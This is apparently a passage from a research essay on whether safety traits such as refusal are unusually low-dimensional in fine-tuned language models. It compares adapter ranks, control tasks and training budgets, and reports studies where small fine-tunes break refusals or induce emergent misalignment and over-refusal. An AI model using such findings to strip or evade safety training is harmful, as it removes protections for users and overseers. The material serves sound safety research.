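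Comparisons between ranks need the same care, because differences in results could come from other training settings rather than from rank. Rao and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a scaling factor α of 256, and a rank-32 adapter with a learning rate of 0.00001 and an α of 64. Software usually multiplies an adapter's output by α divided by the rank, which would make the multiplier 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 2 for the rank-32 adapter. The rank-32 adapter also covered every type of matrix the researchers targeted.

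### Training length and the choice of optimizer

A short training run can also make a task look high-dimensional. A number that changes by at most η per step can't move farther than η times the number of steps. In Kulkarni and colleagues' setup, a single trainable number could move at most about 0.2 in 400 steps. If the solution is 0.3 away from its starting value, training will fail even though one dimension is enough. To avoid this, researchers can train every adapter until its score stops improving, as Prasad and colleagues did when comparing math solutions.

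Even long training may miss a solution in the subspace. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this with LlMBO (Large language Model Bayesian Optimization), which searches the same small subspaces without gradients. It sets the adapter's few numbers, measures what fraction of 256 problems the language model solves, and fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried settings and how uncertain those predictions are. It uses these predictions to choose the next setting and repeats the process about 400 times. The search stays within the range that reinforcement learning could have reached.

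The table shows how many percentage points Qwen2.5-7B gained on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, averaged over eight random draws. Both methods searched the same subspaces.

| Trainable numbers | Gain with reinforcement learning | Gain with LlMBO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 10.3 |

With two trainable numbers, reinforcement learning missed much better settings in the subspaces. If the required gain had been 5 points, the measured dimension would have been 4 with reinforcement learning and 1 with LlMBO. Reinforcement learning also did worse with two numbers than with one, which is possible because each adapter size uses newly drawn directions, so the larger subspace doesn't contain the smaller one.

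LlMBO isn't always better than reinforcement learning. With 256 numbers, it scored 4.7 points lower on average across two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. It can also select settings that appear better only because of noise. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four numbers, its statistical model predicted a 2.3-point gain, but accuracy on new problems fell. A count from either method is therefore an upper limit. Researchers should use the same optimizer for safety and control tasks and test the final setting on new prompts.

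### When full fine-tuning doesn't produce the trait

Both d90 and the gap recovered are measured relative to full fine-tuning, on the assumption that a small adapter can at best roughly match it. This assumption can fail for emergent misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. After training with a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data.

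If the reference run barely produces the trait, 90% of its score is a meaningless target. The two methods also differed in more than size. In the instruction-tuned model, full fine-tuning moved the activations farther from the direction associated with misalignment than any of the adapters did. The learning rates differed by a factor of two, and Drake and Eberstadt found that rank and learning rate both affected how strongly adapters induced misalignment.

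Whether full fine-tuning produces broad misalignment also depends on the data. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice produced it at a rate of about 19%. Researchers can handle both cases by choosing an absolute level of the trait, such as misalignment in 3% of answers, and reporting the smallest adapter that reaches it. They should also report the result of full fine-tuning, to show whether the small adapter matches it or produces a different kind of change.

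### Model size and family

The figure of 200 comes from a model with 355 million weights, and the refusal figure from models with 7 or 8 billion. Larger models tend to need fewer coordinates. For matching questions, BERT-Base needed 8,030 and BERT-Large needed 1,200. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same trend for the paraphrase task across a wide range of pretrained models. Retraining one model at many sizes would have taken too much compute, so the models they compared also differed in how they had been pretrained.

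If the trend continues in newer models, as it did for math in the experiments by Morris and colleagues, the paraphrase task might take far fewer than 200 coordinates in a 7-billion-parameter model. Comparing 200 with a safety figure from a larger model would then make safety look lower-dimensional than a comparison within one model would.

The choice of model family can bias the comparison in either direction. Qwen3-8B reached 94.7% on GSM8K with 13 trainable parameters, while a Llama model reached 85% with about 500. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, so prior knowledge may explain part of the gap. Researchers should therefore repeat any comparison in several families and check whether the ratio between the two parameter counts being compared holds.

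### Activation directions and weight changes

When one activation direction can switch on a trait, the trait's apparent dimension of 1 depends on an informed basis, because researchers extract the direction's thousands of numbers from examples of the trait. Training also might not produce the trait through that direction.

Drake and Eberstadt found that removing a direction from a misaligned model lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Adding it to a model that shared only pretraining with the model the direction came from raised the rate to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. But steering a model toward the same direction during training did not produce the trait.

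During full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, steering away from the direction raised misalignment from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Steering away from random directions did not raise it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that when the training data is openly harmful, the direction is only part of a more distributed solution. If so, a count of one direction would be a poor estimate of how many weight coordinates training requires.

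Comparing an activation count for refusal with a weight count for math will therefore usually make safety look lower-dimensional. Researchers should compare the number of activation directions for refusal with the number for an ordinary habit, such as answering in rhyme, and compare weight counts only with other weight counts. They also need to check patterns in the weights against the model's behavior. Rao and colleagues tracked sudden turns in the direction of adapter weights during training and found that the turns didn't consistently coincide with misaligned behavior.

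### What a comparable figure must include

A paper that gives a figure for the size of a safety change should report at least the following:

- The number of trainable numbers, their precision and the matrices they affect, with the rank stated separately.
- The source of the directions, including any examples used to find them and the number of candidates the researchers chose from.
- The training method, the number and length of the examples, the number of steps, the optimizer and the learning rates tried.
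- The scores before training, at each adapter size and after full fine-tuning, with the spread over several random draws.
- The same measurements for at least one task without safety content, in the same checkpoint.

With invented numbers, such a result might be reported like this: "In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, restoring refusals took 60 random coordinates (40 to 90 across eight draws), and restoring database queries took 70 (45 to 110), with the same training method, answer length, learning rates and threshold." The figure of 60 alone would not show whether refusal is unusually low-dimensional. The comparison with database queries would give little reason to think it is, because the ranges overlap.

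## Control tasks matched for difficulty

Suppose restoring refusals took 60 random coordinates and restoring database queries took 600, in the same model and with the same training method. Difficulty alone might explain the gap, because a refusal is shorter than a query and harder to get wrong, and any task that easy might take about 60 coordinates. A fair comparison needs a control task with no safety content that is as hard to learn as refusing. Difficulty can be measured in several ways, and tasks that match on one measure can differ widely on another.

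### Random labels as a control for probes

Control tasks come from research on probes, which examine a model without changing it. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. If the probe is accurate, the activations may encode the property, or the probe may have learned the answers from its training data.

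To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave the same probe a second task with meaningless answers. They picked one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The activations can't contain invented tags, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

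selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The more complex probe could learn almost any tags, so its high score on the real ones is weak evidence about the activations. Shrinking its hidden layer raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its score on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

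### From reading a model to changing it

In fine-tuning, the adapter takes the place of the probe. When a tiny adapter teaches a model to refuse, refusal may be unusually cheap to learn, or the adapter may be able to teach almost anything. Training an adapter of the same size on a control task helps to decide. For an adapter with d trainable numbers,

selectivity(d) = gap recovered on the safety task − gap recovered on the control task

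Selectivity is calculated from the gap recovered instead of accuracy because the two tasks may start from different scores. It will be near zero if d, the number of trainable parameters, is too small for both tasks or large enough for both. If refusal needed 60 parameters and the control needed 600, an adapter with 200 would show a large difference, but a rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 2.5 million, would show almost none. Researchers therefore need to measure selectivity at many values of d.

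Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn the random tags, with no help from the model. This assumption already fails for some probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe, and it scored 74.48% on random tags, just 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. The assumption also fails for adapters. An adapter can't do anything without the model, so its score on a control task always reflects both the adapter and the model.

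The other problem is that random tags are harder to learn than real ones. That suited Hewitt and Liang, who wanted to measure how much a probe could memorize. In fine-tuning, comparison with a random control would make any behavior that follows a sensible rule look low-dimensional, including refusal.

### Measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of difficulty is the starting loss, which shows how low a probability the model gives the target answers before training. It doesn't show how fast the loss will fall. Suppose a model must decline half of 100 prompts and starts with a 50% chance of deciding correctly on each, a loss of 1 bit per prompt. The starting loss is the same whether the model must decline the prompts about weapons or a half chosen at random.

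Suppose the model learns the weapons rule after five of 100 prompts, and its loss drops from 1 bit to 0.1 bits per prompt. The excess description length (EDL), the usable information that training adds, is then (5 × 1 + 95 × 0.1) − 100 × 0.1 = 4.5 bits. EDL is zero for the coin tosses, as it is for any random labels. EDL therefore ranks the coin tosses as the easier task, although memorizing them would take far more coordinates.

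Few-shot accuracy, the model's score when the prompt contains a few solved examples, would separate these two tasks. No weights change, so it comes closer than starting loss to measuring what the model already knows. But it can miss differences in the answers that training has to fit. A model might follow four examples of declining as reliably as four examples of rhyming, even though the answers are ten words long in one task and 200 in the other.

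EDL covers the whole course of learning, but it combines how often a rule applies with how much effect it has when it does. Donoway and colleagues show that learning a rule that reduces loss by Δ bits on a fraction π of prompts reduces the average test loss by about π × Δ. For example, the average falls by 1 bit for both a refusal rule worth 20 bits on 5% of prompts and a style rule worth 1 bit on every prompt, but only the refusal rule requires the model to recognize when the rule applies. EDL also depends on the optimizer and learning rate, which is another reason to keep these the same for both tasks.

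The wording of the answers can affect which rule the model learns. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits safety answers into a stock refusal and a reason for refusing. Training on the stock refusals made models rely on surface cues, which leads them to confuse questions about shooting a person with ones about shooting a photo. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and kept safety comparable. If the safety task uses stock refusals, the control answers should be just as uniform.

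The rule for when to act is the hardest property to match, because a model may learn a simpler rule than its trainers intended. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse manipulative political requests and still answer ordinary political questions. Training on refusals alone raised refusals of the manipulative requests from 9.47% to 84.75%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts that sound dangerous from 2% to 74%. If a small adapter had produced this result, its size would measure the dimension of a much less selective rule than the intended one.

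López-Ávila and colleagues added pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts to the training data. On new pairs, false refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. A safety task and its control should both include such pairs, and the model should have to handle both prompts in each pair correctly.

Psychologists who compare two abilities check that the tests are equally sensitive as well as equally hard. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* did this for a verbal and a spatial memory task before concluding that anxiety affects them differently. Average sensitivity was 33 for the verbal task and 49 for the spatial one, and the study treated them as equal because the difference wasn't statistically significant. But with about two dozen participants, a significance test can easily miss a real difference. For fine-tuning, it would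 be safer to set a margin in advance, such as three percentage points of few-shot accuracy, and reject any pair of tasks that differs by more.

### Candidate controls

| Control task | What it tests | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Decline questions about gardening | Whether declining is cheaper when the reason is harm, as the safety-specific view predicts | Prior knowledge, since chat models have practice in refusing harmful requests but not gardening questions |
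| Always answer in French | Whether any familiar behavior is this cheap, as the general view predicts | Answer length, and the decision about when to act |
| Always answer in rhyme, after learning and losing the habit | Whether a lost habit returns as cheaply as lost refusals, as the prior-knowledge view predicts | Answer length, and the decision about when to act |
| Decline for lack of knowledge | Whether safety refusals are cheaper than refusals on other grounds | Any mechanism that the two kinds of refusal share, and the need to judge one's own knowledge |
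| Decline a random half of the prompts | Whether the adapter is large enough to produce almost any behavior, which would support the general view | Difficulty, since the model has no rule to learn |

Answering in French or in rhyme applies to every prompt, so these tasks are better matches for refusing everything than for refusing only harmful requests, which also requires the model to decide which prompts qualify. Researchers could add a similar decision by having the model answer in French only when a question is about gardening.

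The random rule may be easier to memorize than it looks. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that adapters store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Each decision to decline or answer takes 1 bit to store, so memorizing 1,000 of them should take about 300 to 500 parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter with 2.5 million parameters could hold about 5 million decisions. A rank-1 adapter could therefore learn a random rule over a few thousand prompts, and the rule matching refusal's rank would mean very little.

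According to *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026), a low-rank adapter trained on far more random labels than it can store fits the dominant regular pattern in the data instead of memorizing the labels. The random-rule task has no such pattern, so performance on the training prompts should drop toward chance. The number of prompts at which this happens would show how much the adapter can memorize, as Hewitt and Liang's control does for a probe.

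A closer copy of their design would toss a coin for each topic, so that the model might decline every question about astronomy and answer every question about cooking. The model could then apply the rule to new questions, and researchers could make the task harder by adding topics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the original design because a word such as "love" gets the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb, so the task ignores context. A rule based on topic would have the same weakness because it would ignore what the user wants to do with the information, which is often what makes a request harmful.

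Researchers can also keep the prompts and change only the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does this for 12 of its 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Each control model trains on good answers to the same prompts, with the same settings and random seed. This rules out the prompts and the training setup as causes of the misalignment. But a chat model usually gives good answers already, so the control has little to learn and isn't matched for difficulty.

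### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Of the five controls in the table, declining for lack of knowledge has the most evidence behind it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares it with safety refusals using 213 sets of four prompts. The prompts in each set share a topic and nearly all their wording. In one set, the user asks for a phone number in each prompt. The model should decline when the number belongs to a character in a made-up novel, because it can't know the answer, or to a named neighbor, because the number is private. It should answer when the number belongs to the Library of Congress or the management office of an apartment building.

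Son and colleagues studied three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with versions they trained on both kinds of refusal. They used one dataset for each kind and the same training settings throughout, but varied the order of the datasets. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Training | Harmful requests refused | Safe prompts refused | Math problems solved |
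|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 26.4 | 65.5 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 69.4 | 15.2 | 66.6 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 95.4 | 74.8 | 35.3 |
| Both mixed together | 70.8 | 16.0 | 52.3 |

Training on the same two datasets produced a useful model when knowledge came first and a model that refused most safe prompts when safety came first. Son and colleagues suggest that training on safety first broadly suppresses answering. But knowledge training alone raised refusals of safe prompts from 26.4% to 59.6%. The safety dataset also trains models not to refuse harmless requests, so the later knowledge training may have undone that effect. Either way, researchers comparing the two tasks should train a model on each one separately from the same checkpoint, so that neither task starts from a model the other has changed.

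Son and colleagues compared the two kinds of refusal inside the models by subtracting the activations for each answerable prompt from those for the matching prompt that the model should decline. They averaged these differences to get one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models.

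They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction halfway between them. This isn't separate evidence, because the projection follows from the cosine c:

projection = √((1 + c)/2)

Even two perpendicular directions would have a projection of 0.71. The cosine itself shows that the two kinds of refusal share a lot but are not the same.

The sharing was also asymmetric. A classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their answerable counterparts was right 80–86% of the time on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58–63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Reversing the order of training did not remove the asymmetry. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and later layers determine the reason, with knowledge refusals depending more on the later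 stage.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the measured overlap depends heavily on how well the prompts match. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. The cosine between the directions for safety refusals and for refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities, such as transcribing audio, was 0.69 when both sets of prompts came from one benchmark and 0.30 when the safety prompts came from another. The harmless prompts used for comparison came from the second benchmark in both cases, so some of the 0.69 may reflect the first benchmark's style. Son and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only a few words between prompts.

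Neither comparison shows whether safety refusals are easier to train. Both concern directions in the activations, and Son and colleagues adjusted every weight in their training runs. They also kept only the sets of prompts that all six models already handled correctly, so those models had nothing left to learn from them. The prompts would still be a good starting point for a fine-tuning comparison if researchers began with a model that fails on them.

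### One matched pair from start to finish

Both tasks can use questions of the form "How can I find the phone number for …?", along with similar templates for addresses and email accounts. In the safety task, the model should decline when the target is a private person and answer when it is an office. In the control, it might decline when the target is a library founded before 1900 and answer when the library is newer. Refusals in the safety task read "I can't help find a number for a private person." Refusals in the control replace "a private person" with "an old library".

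The researchers first train a chat model to answer all these questions, so that it declines only 2% of them. A declining answer then has a starting loss of −log₂ 0.02, or 5.6 bits. Next they compare the tasks, with results like these invented ones:

| Measure | Private people | Old libraries | All libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined before training | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Starting loss of the decision to decline | 5.6 bits | 5.6 bits | 5.6 bits |
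| Length of a refusal | 10 words | 10 words | 10 words |
| Correct decisions with four examples in the prompt | 93% | 61% | 92% |
| Correct decisions by a simple keyword classifier | 70% | 55% | 71% |

The old libraries match on the first three measures but fail on few-shot accuracy, probably because the model doesn't know when many libraries opened. The researchers therefore switch to a simpler rule, to decline for any library and answer for museums, and this control passes. They leave out names that contain the word "library", because those would make the rule too easy, and use names such as the Bodleian instead.

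Researchers should report EDL but not use it to choose the control task. If refusal depends on few directions, learning it may also take little information. A control task chosen for its equally low EDL might also depend on few directions, which would remove the difference in dimensionality that the experiment is meant to detect.

The researchers then train each task separately, increasing the number of random coordinates until the model recovers 90% of the gap on new templates. They do this with two starting models. The first was never trained on the library rule. For the second, they taught the chat model the library rule at the start, so the later training to answer every question removed it along with the privacy rule. They repeat the matching checks on the second model because the earlier training on the library rule could change the results.

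The numbers below are invented and show coordinates for the privacy rule, then for the library rule.

| Explanation | Library rule never taught | Library rule taught, then removed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety traits are unusually low-dimensional | 50 and 500 | 50 and 500 |
| Fine-tuning changes are generally low-dimensional | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Prior knowledge sets the size | 50 and more than 50 | 50 and 50 |

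The prior-knowledge view gives only a vague prediction for the first model. The model already knows what libraries are and how to decline, so only the link between them is new, and we can't say in advance how many dimensions it should take to learn that link. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests we should expect few if the high few-shot accuracy means that the behavior is already latent. The second model gives a clearer test of the safety-specific view because it has learned and lost both rules. If relearning the privacy rule took far fewer dimensions than relearning the other rule, prior knowledge would be a poor explanation. One pair of rules could still be a fluke, so the experiment would need many pairs.

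### Controls that resemble safety too closely

The control task only has to match refusal on properties that could make any task low-dimensional, such as short answers or an easy rule. It should differ on the property in dispute, which here is whether the model declines because the request is harmful. For example, the control could be declining to look up libraries, which protects nobody from harm. Each further similarity removes something that might make safety special, and a control that matched refusal in every respect would itself be a safety task.

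The objection is harder to answer if declining is itself what makes safety traits low-dimensional. Safety training may have built a general refusal mechanism that the library rule can also use. Joad and colleagues found some support for a shared mechanism. When they pushed activations far enough along any of their 11 directions, including those from incomplete or unanswerable questions, the models refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and in most cases refused more than 90% of each. A tie between the privacy and library rules in the experiment above could therefore hide a real advantage that both get from safety training.

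A third task would help, in which the model answers in French when the target is a library and in English when it is a museum. It should pass the same checks as the other two, except for answer length, which the researchers could equalize by asking for one-sentence answers. If the privacy rule needs fewer dimensions than both library rules, harm matters. If all three need about the same number, neither harm nor declining matters. If the two declining rules need few dimensions and the French rule needs many, the results support a narrower version of the safety-specific view, in which models have a low-dimensional mechanism for refusing that works as well for libraries as for private people.

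## Removing a trait and acquiring a skill on equal budgets

A hundred harmful examples broke Llama-3.1's refusals, whereas Qwen's 15-point gain in math took thousands of problems. Comparisons like this don't show on their own that safety is unusually easy to change, because the two cases differ both in whether they concern safety and in whether training removes a behavior or improves a skill. If traits are generally easier to remove than skills are to acquire, refusals will break easily even if safety isn't special.

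Separating the effect of content (safety or neutral) from the effect of direction (removal or acquisition) requires testing all four combinations. The experiments described earlier cover both removal and acquisition for safety. For neutral content, *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) disabled ordinary abilities such as translation, and *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (Zheng, Warichet and colleagues, 2026) taught models facts they could not have known.

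| Content | Removal | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Zhang and colleagues broke refusals in 7–8B chat models | Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught refusals to reasoning models |
| Neutral | Fu and colleagues disabled translation, arithmetic and other abilities | Zheng and colleagues taught geographic facts with invented names |

Each cell has its own models, data and measure of success, so we can't just subtract one from another. Two studies come closer to filling the whole table. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) describe experiments that trained models toward safe answers and then away from them, and did the same with positive film reviews. But both measured training in examples and steps, so their results concern speed rather than dimension.

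Whether a change counts as removal or acquisition also depends on how the behavior is described, because removing refusal is the same as acquiring compliance. Here, removal means making the named behavior rarer. Even with this definition, removing refusal moves a model back toward how it behaved after pretraining, while removing translation takes away something it learned in pretraining.

### Disabling ordinary abilities

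Fu and colleagues built small question sets for 24 abilities, each question with a right and a wrong answer. For "Translate 'cat' to French", these were "chat" and "chien". They trained an adapter to lower

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

and penalized any effect the adapter had on ordinary text. They varied the adapter's rank on five abilities in Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell. The "recipient" task is to work out who receives an object in a sentence such as "Alice gave a book to …".

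| Rank | Translation | Common sense | Recipient | Moral reasoning | Analogies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 28 | 44 | 34 | 26 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 43 | 28 | 20 | 26 |
| 4 | 13 | 3 | 25 | 31 | 27 | 20 |
| 8 | 15 | 3 | 25 | 28 | 20 | 18 |

Rank 2 gave the most consistent results, lowering every score by at least 20 points while barely changing how well the model predicted ordinary text. Fu and colleagues conclude that two dimensions are enough to disable most abilities, but say the two they found may not be the only such set or the smallest.

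The differences between ranks are less informative. Each test set had only 20 to 40 questions, so a gap of 3 points is about one question. A rank-8 adapter can also make every change a rank-2 adapter can, so its weaker results must come from the training rather than the structure of the ability. If the scaling factor α stayed at 16, as in the main experiments, the multiplier on the adapter's output fell from 16 at rank 1 to 2 at rank 8.

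Moral reasoning is the closest of the five to safety content, and it fell the most at three of the four ranks, which slightly favors the safety-specific view. But answering questions such as whether it is wrong to steal isn't the same as declining a request. The moral preferences may also have been weak to begin with. In the worked examples, the right answer started out only 1 to 2 percentage points more probable than the wrong one for moral questions, compared with 78 to 92 points for translation.

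If a small change is enough to remove any trait or skill, the small size of the change that breaks refusals is not evidence that safety traits are unusually low-dimensional. One reason to expect this is that there are usually far more ways to fail at a task than to succeed. In the toy problem with ten sums, a random plane needs ten dimensions to reach a solution, but one dimension is enough to leave it, because almost any movement makes at least one sum wrong.

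This argument covers only the crudest kind of removal. Adding random noise can destroy an ability, but it damages others too. When Fu and colleagues added noise to the components that one older method had identified, accuracy on the recipient task fell by 18 points, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 11 to 210. By contrast, a model that has lost its refusals still writes fluent answers to the requests it used to decline. A fair neutral comparison therefore has to replace one working behavior with another and preserve everything else.

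Some removals also benefit from a higher rank. *LUNE* (2025) and *Recover-to-Forget* (2025), two methods for making models forget chosen material, both became more effective as the rank rose from 2 to 16. The evidence therefore supports the claim that many abilities can be disabled at low rank, but not that a rank of 1 or 2 is best for all of them.

### Whether a disabled ability is gone

Fu and colleagues tried to disable each of the 24 abilities separately in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Translation accuracy fell from 82.5% to 57.5% and arithmetic from 100% to 0%, but spatial reasoning rose from 72.5% to 75%. Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one, so guessing would give about 50%.

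Translation accuracy ended close to chance, while on arithmetic the model preferred the wrong answer every time. A model that had lost all arithmetic ability would be unlikely to do that unless the wrong answers shared some surface feature. A simpler explanation is that the training loss keeps falling after the two answers become equally likely, so it can reward the model for reversing its preference. If so, the adapter reversed the model's preference without removing its arithmetic ability.

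Other experiments separate what a model produces from what it retains. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representations of French began to degrade only after about step 100. Until then, it recovered its French as soon as French text returned to the training data. Relearning became much harder afterwards.

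In a companion experiment with an artificial grammar, they worked out how both times depend on the learning rate η:

steps until the output disappears ∝ 1/η

steps until the representation degrades ∝ 1/η²

The behavior disappears from the output because successive updates push the weights in the same direction, moving them a distance of about ηt after t steps at learning rate η. The underlying representation degrades through random fluctuations that partly cancel, so they move the weights only about η√t. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore multiplies the steps needed to remove the behavior by ten and the steps needed to erase the representation by a hundred.

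Safety training shows a similar split. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 138 versions of eight chat models after fine-tuning on ordinary data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them, but a classifier fitted to the original models' activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138. Fine-tuning left most of what refusal requires intact, even in the models that refused less often.

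The same is true of deliberate forgetting. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing methods suppress a model's output but leave the knowledge in its hidden representations. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on separate, harmless data.

Studies that contrast losing safety with gaining a skill are often comparing suppressing an output with building a new ability. A relearning test would show whether the removed ability was suppressed or erased. After disabling translation, for example, researchers could train the model on a few translated words and check whether it can translate other words again. If it can, they should compare the removal with an equally shallow acquisition, such as adopting a new answer format.

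### Acquiring new facts

Zheng and colleagues chose a task that requires the model to learn new facts. They took real relations between places in 14 small cities from OpenStreetMap and replaced every name with a code, which removed almost all the clues that real names would have given the model. They wrote 1,938 training questions, such as which road is nearest to a given place, and then tested the models on 900 reworded questions about the same facts.

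Their main experiments used QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights at reduced precision to save memory. They also ran ordinary LoRA on Qwen3-1.7B as a control. The table's last column gives the average score on five tests of other abilities, including coding, reasoning and following instructions.

| Rank | Reworded questions correct | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76% | 57.0% |
| 16 | 79% | 52.0% |
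| 32 | 86% | 40.2% |

Quadrupling the rank raised the score on the facts by 10 points and lowered the score on everything else by almost 17. Part of that loss could come from learning more, so Zheng and colleagues compared checkpoints of the larger Qwen3-4B that had learned about equally well. Higher ranks still did more damage. Among checkpoints that scored 83–86% on reworded questions, the model retained 91% of its original score on other abilities at rank 16, 83% at rank 32 and 34% at rank 64.

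These results, compared with the rank-2 removals, suggest that acquiring a skill takes more capacity than removing a trait. But full fine-tuning got only 76% of the reworded questions right, and it can't have lacked capacity, because it can make any change an adapter can. Its learning rate was ten times lower than the adapters', so higher ranks may have done better partly because training moved the weights further.

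The amount of training differed even more between the two studies. Disabling an ability took roughly 80 to 160 steps, estimated from the size of the question sets, whereas learning the facts took about 12,000. Each removal also targeted a single ability, while the acquisition study taught well over a thousand separate associations. A fairer comparison would teach a model a set of facts and then remove the same set.

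### What can be held equal

The most common budget is the number of examples, which matters most when examples are expensive to write. It is a poor measure of how much training a model receives. Fine-tuning usually scores only the tokens in the answer, and answers vary enormously in length. Zheng and colleagues trained on answers as short as "yes", while a worked math solution can run to hundreds of tokens. With invented but realistic lengths, equal example counts look like this:

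| | Map facts | Math solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scored tokens per example | 8 | 400 |
| Scored tokens in total | 8,000 | 400,000 |
| Examples that fit in 8,000 scored tokens | 1,000 | 20 |

If both runs use the same number of examples, the math run gets 50 times as many scored tokens. Matching the number of scored tokens instead leaves the math run with only 20 problems, which may be too few to show the model what the task is. Researchers should run the comparison both ways, because a conclusion that holds under only one budget depends on the choice of budget as much as on the task.

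Equal steps don't guarantee equal training either, because learning rates can differ. In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 94,000 math examples. Rank hardly affected average math scores, which were 42.6% at rank 16, 42.0% at rank 32 and 42.5% with full fine-tuning. Other abilities fell by only about 2 points. The researchers suggest that the math training reinforced skills the model already had, which fits the prior-knowledge view. But the adapters trained on the map facts for 100 passes and on the math for only one, with a learning rate 20 times lower for math. The product of steps and learning rate, which limits how far each trained weight can move, was about 80 times higher for the facts. Rank may therefore have mattered little in math because the training was lighter.

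Giving adapters on two models the same rank doesn't necessarily give them the same number of trainable parameters. With adapters on every linear layer, rank 8 in Qwen3-1.7B has about six times as many trainable parameters as rank 2 in Llama-3.2-1B, although the rank is only four times as high.

The update norm measures how far the weights moved in the end. Zheng and colleagues report it as a root mean square:

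update size = √(sum of squared weight changes / number of weights)

Higher ranks produced larger updates in their experiments, although every adapter had the same learning rate and output multiplier. To equalize update norms, researchers can stop each run when the norm reaches a chosen value, or set the learning rates so that updates grow equally fast. However, the norm doesn't measure direction, and some directions affect behavior far more than others.

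Divergence from the original model measures the change in its predictions instead. If p₀ is the original model's distribution over the next token and p the new one, a symmetric version is

divergence = ½ [KL(p₀ ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ p₀)]

where KL(a ‖ b) is the average of log(a/b) over tokens drawn from a. Suppose training raises the probability of declining a request from 1% to 99%. The divergence at that decision is 6.5 bits, whatever the request is about. Matching divergence on the target prompts would therefore mostly force the two behaviors to change by the same amount. It is more useful to match it on unrelated text, where it measures side effects.

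No two runs can match on all six of these budgets. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) matched prompts and gradient updates when they compared ways of removing unwanted behaviors they had planted, in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. But one method trained on one answer per prompt and another on four, so the number of scored tokens still differed.

Researchers should therefore report a curve for each budget they vary and record the others. Suppose that after 100 examples, removal is 60% complete and acquisition 20%, and that after 10,000, removal is 80% complete and acquisition 95%. Removal would look easier than acquisition at the smaller budget but harder at the larger one. Researchers should also run several random seeds for each point on a curve. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, runs that differed only in their seed ended up as much as 26 points apart in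 harmful compliance.

### Drift back toward pretraining behavior

Removal could still be easier on equal budgets if models tend to return to their earlier behavior, as Poppi and Lukas propose. Ji and colleagues, who call this tendency elasticity, treat a model as a compressor of all its training data. They prove, under assumptions about how that data is distributed, that further training worsens the fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

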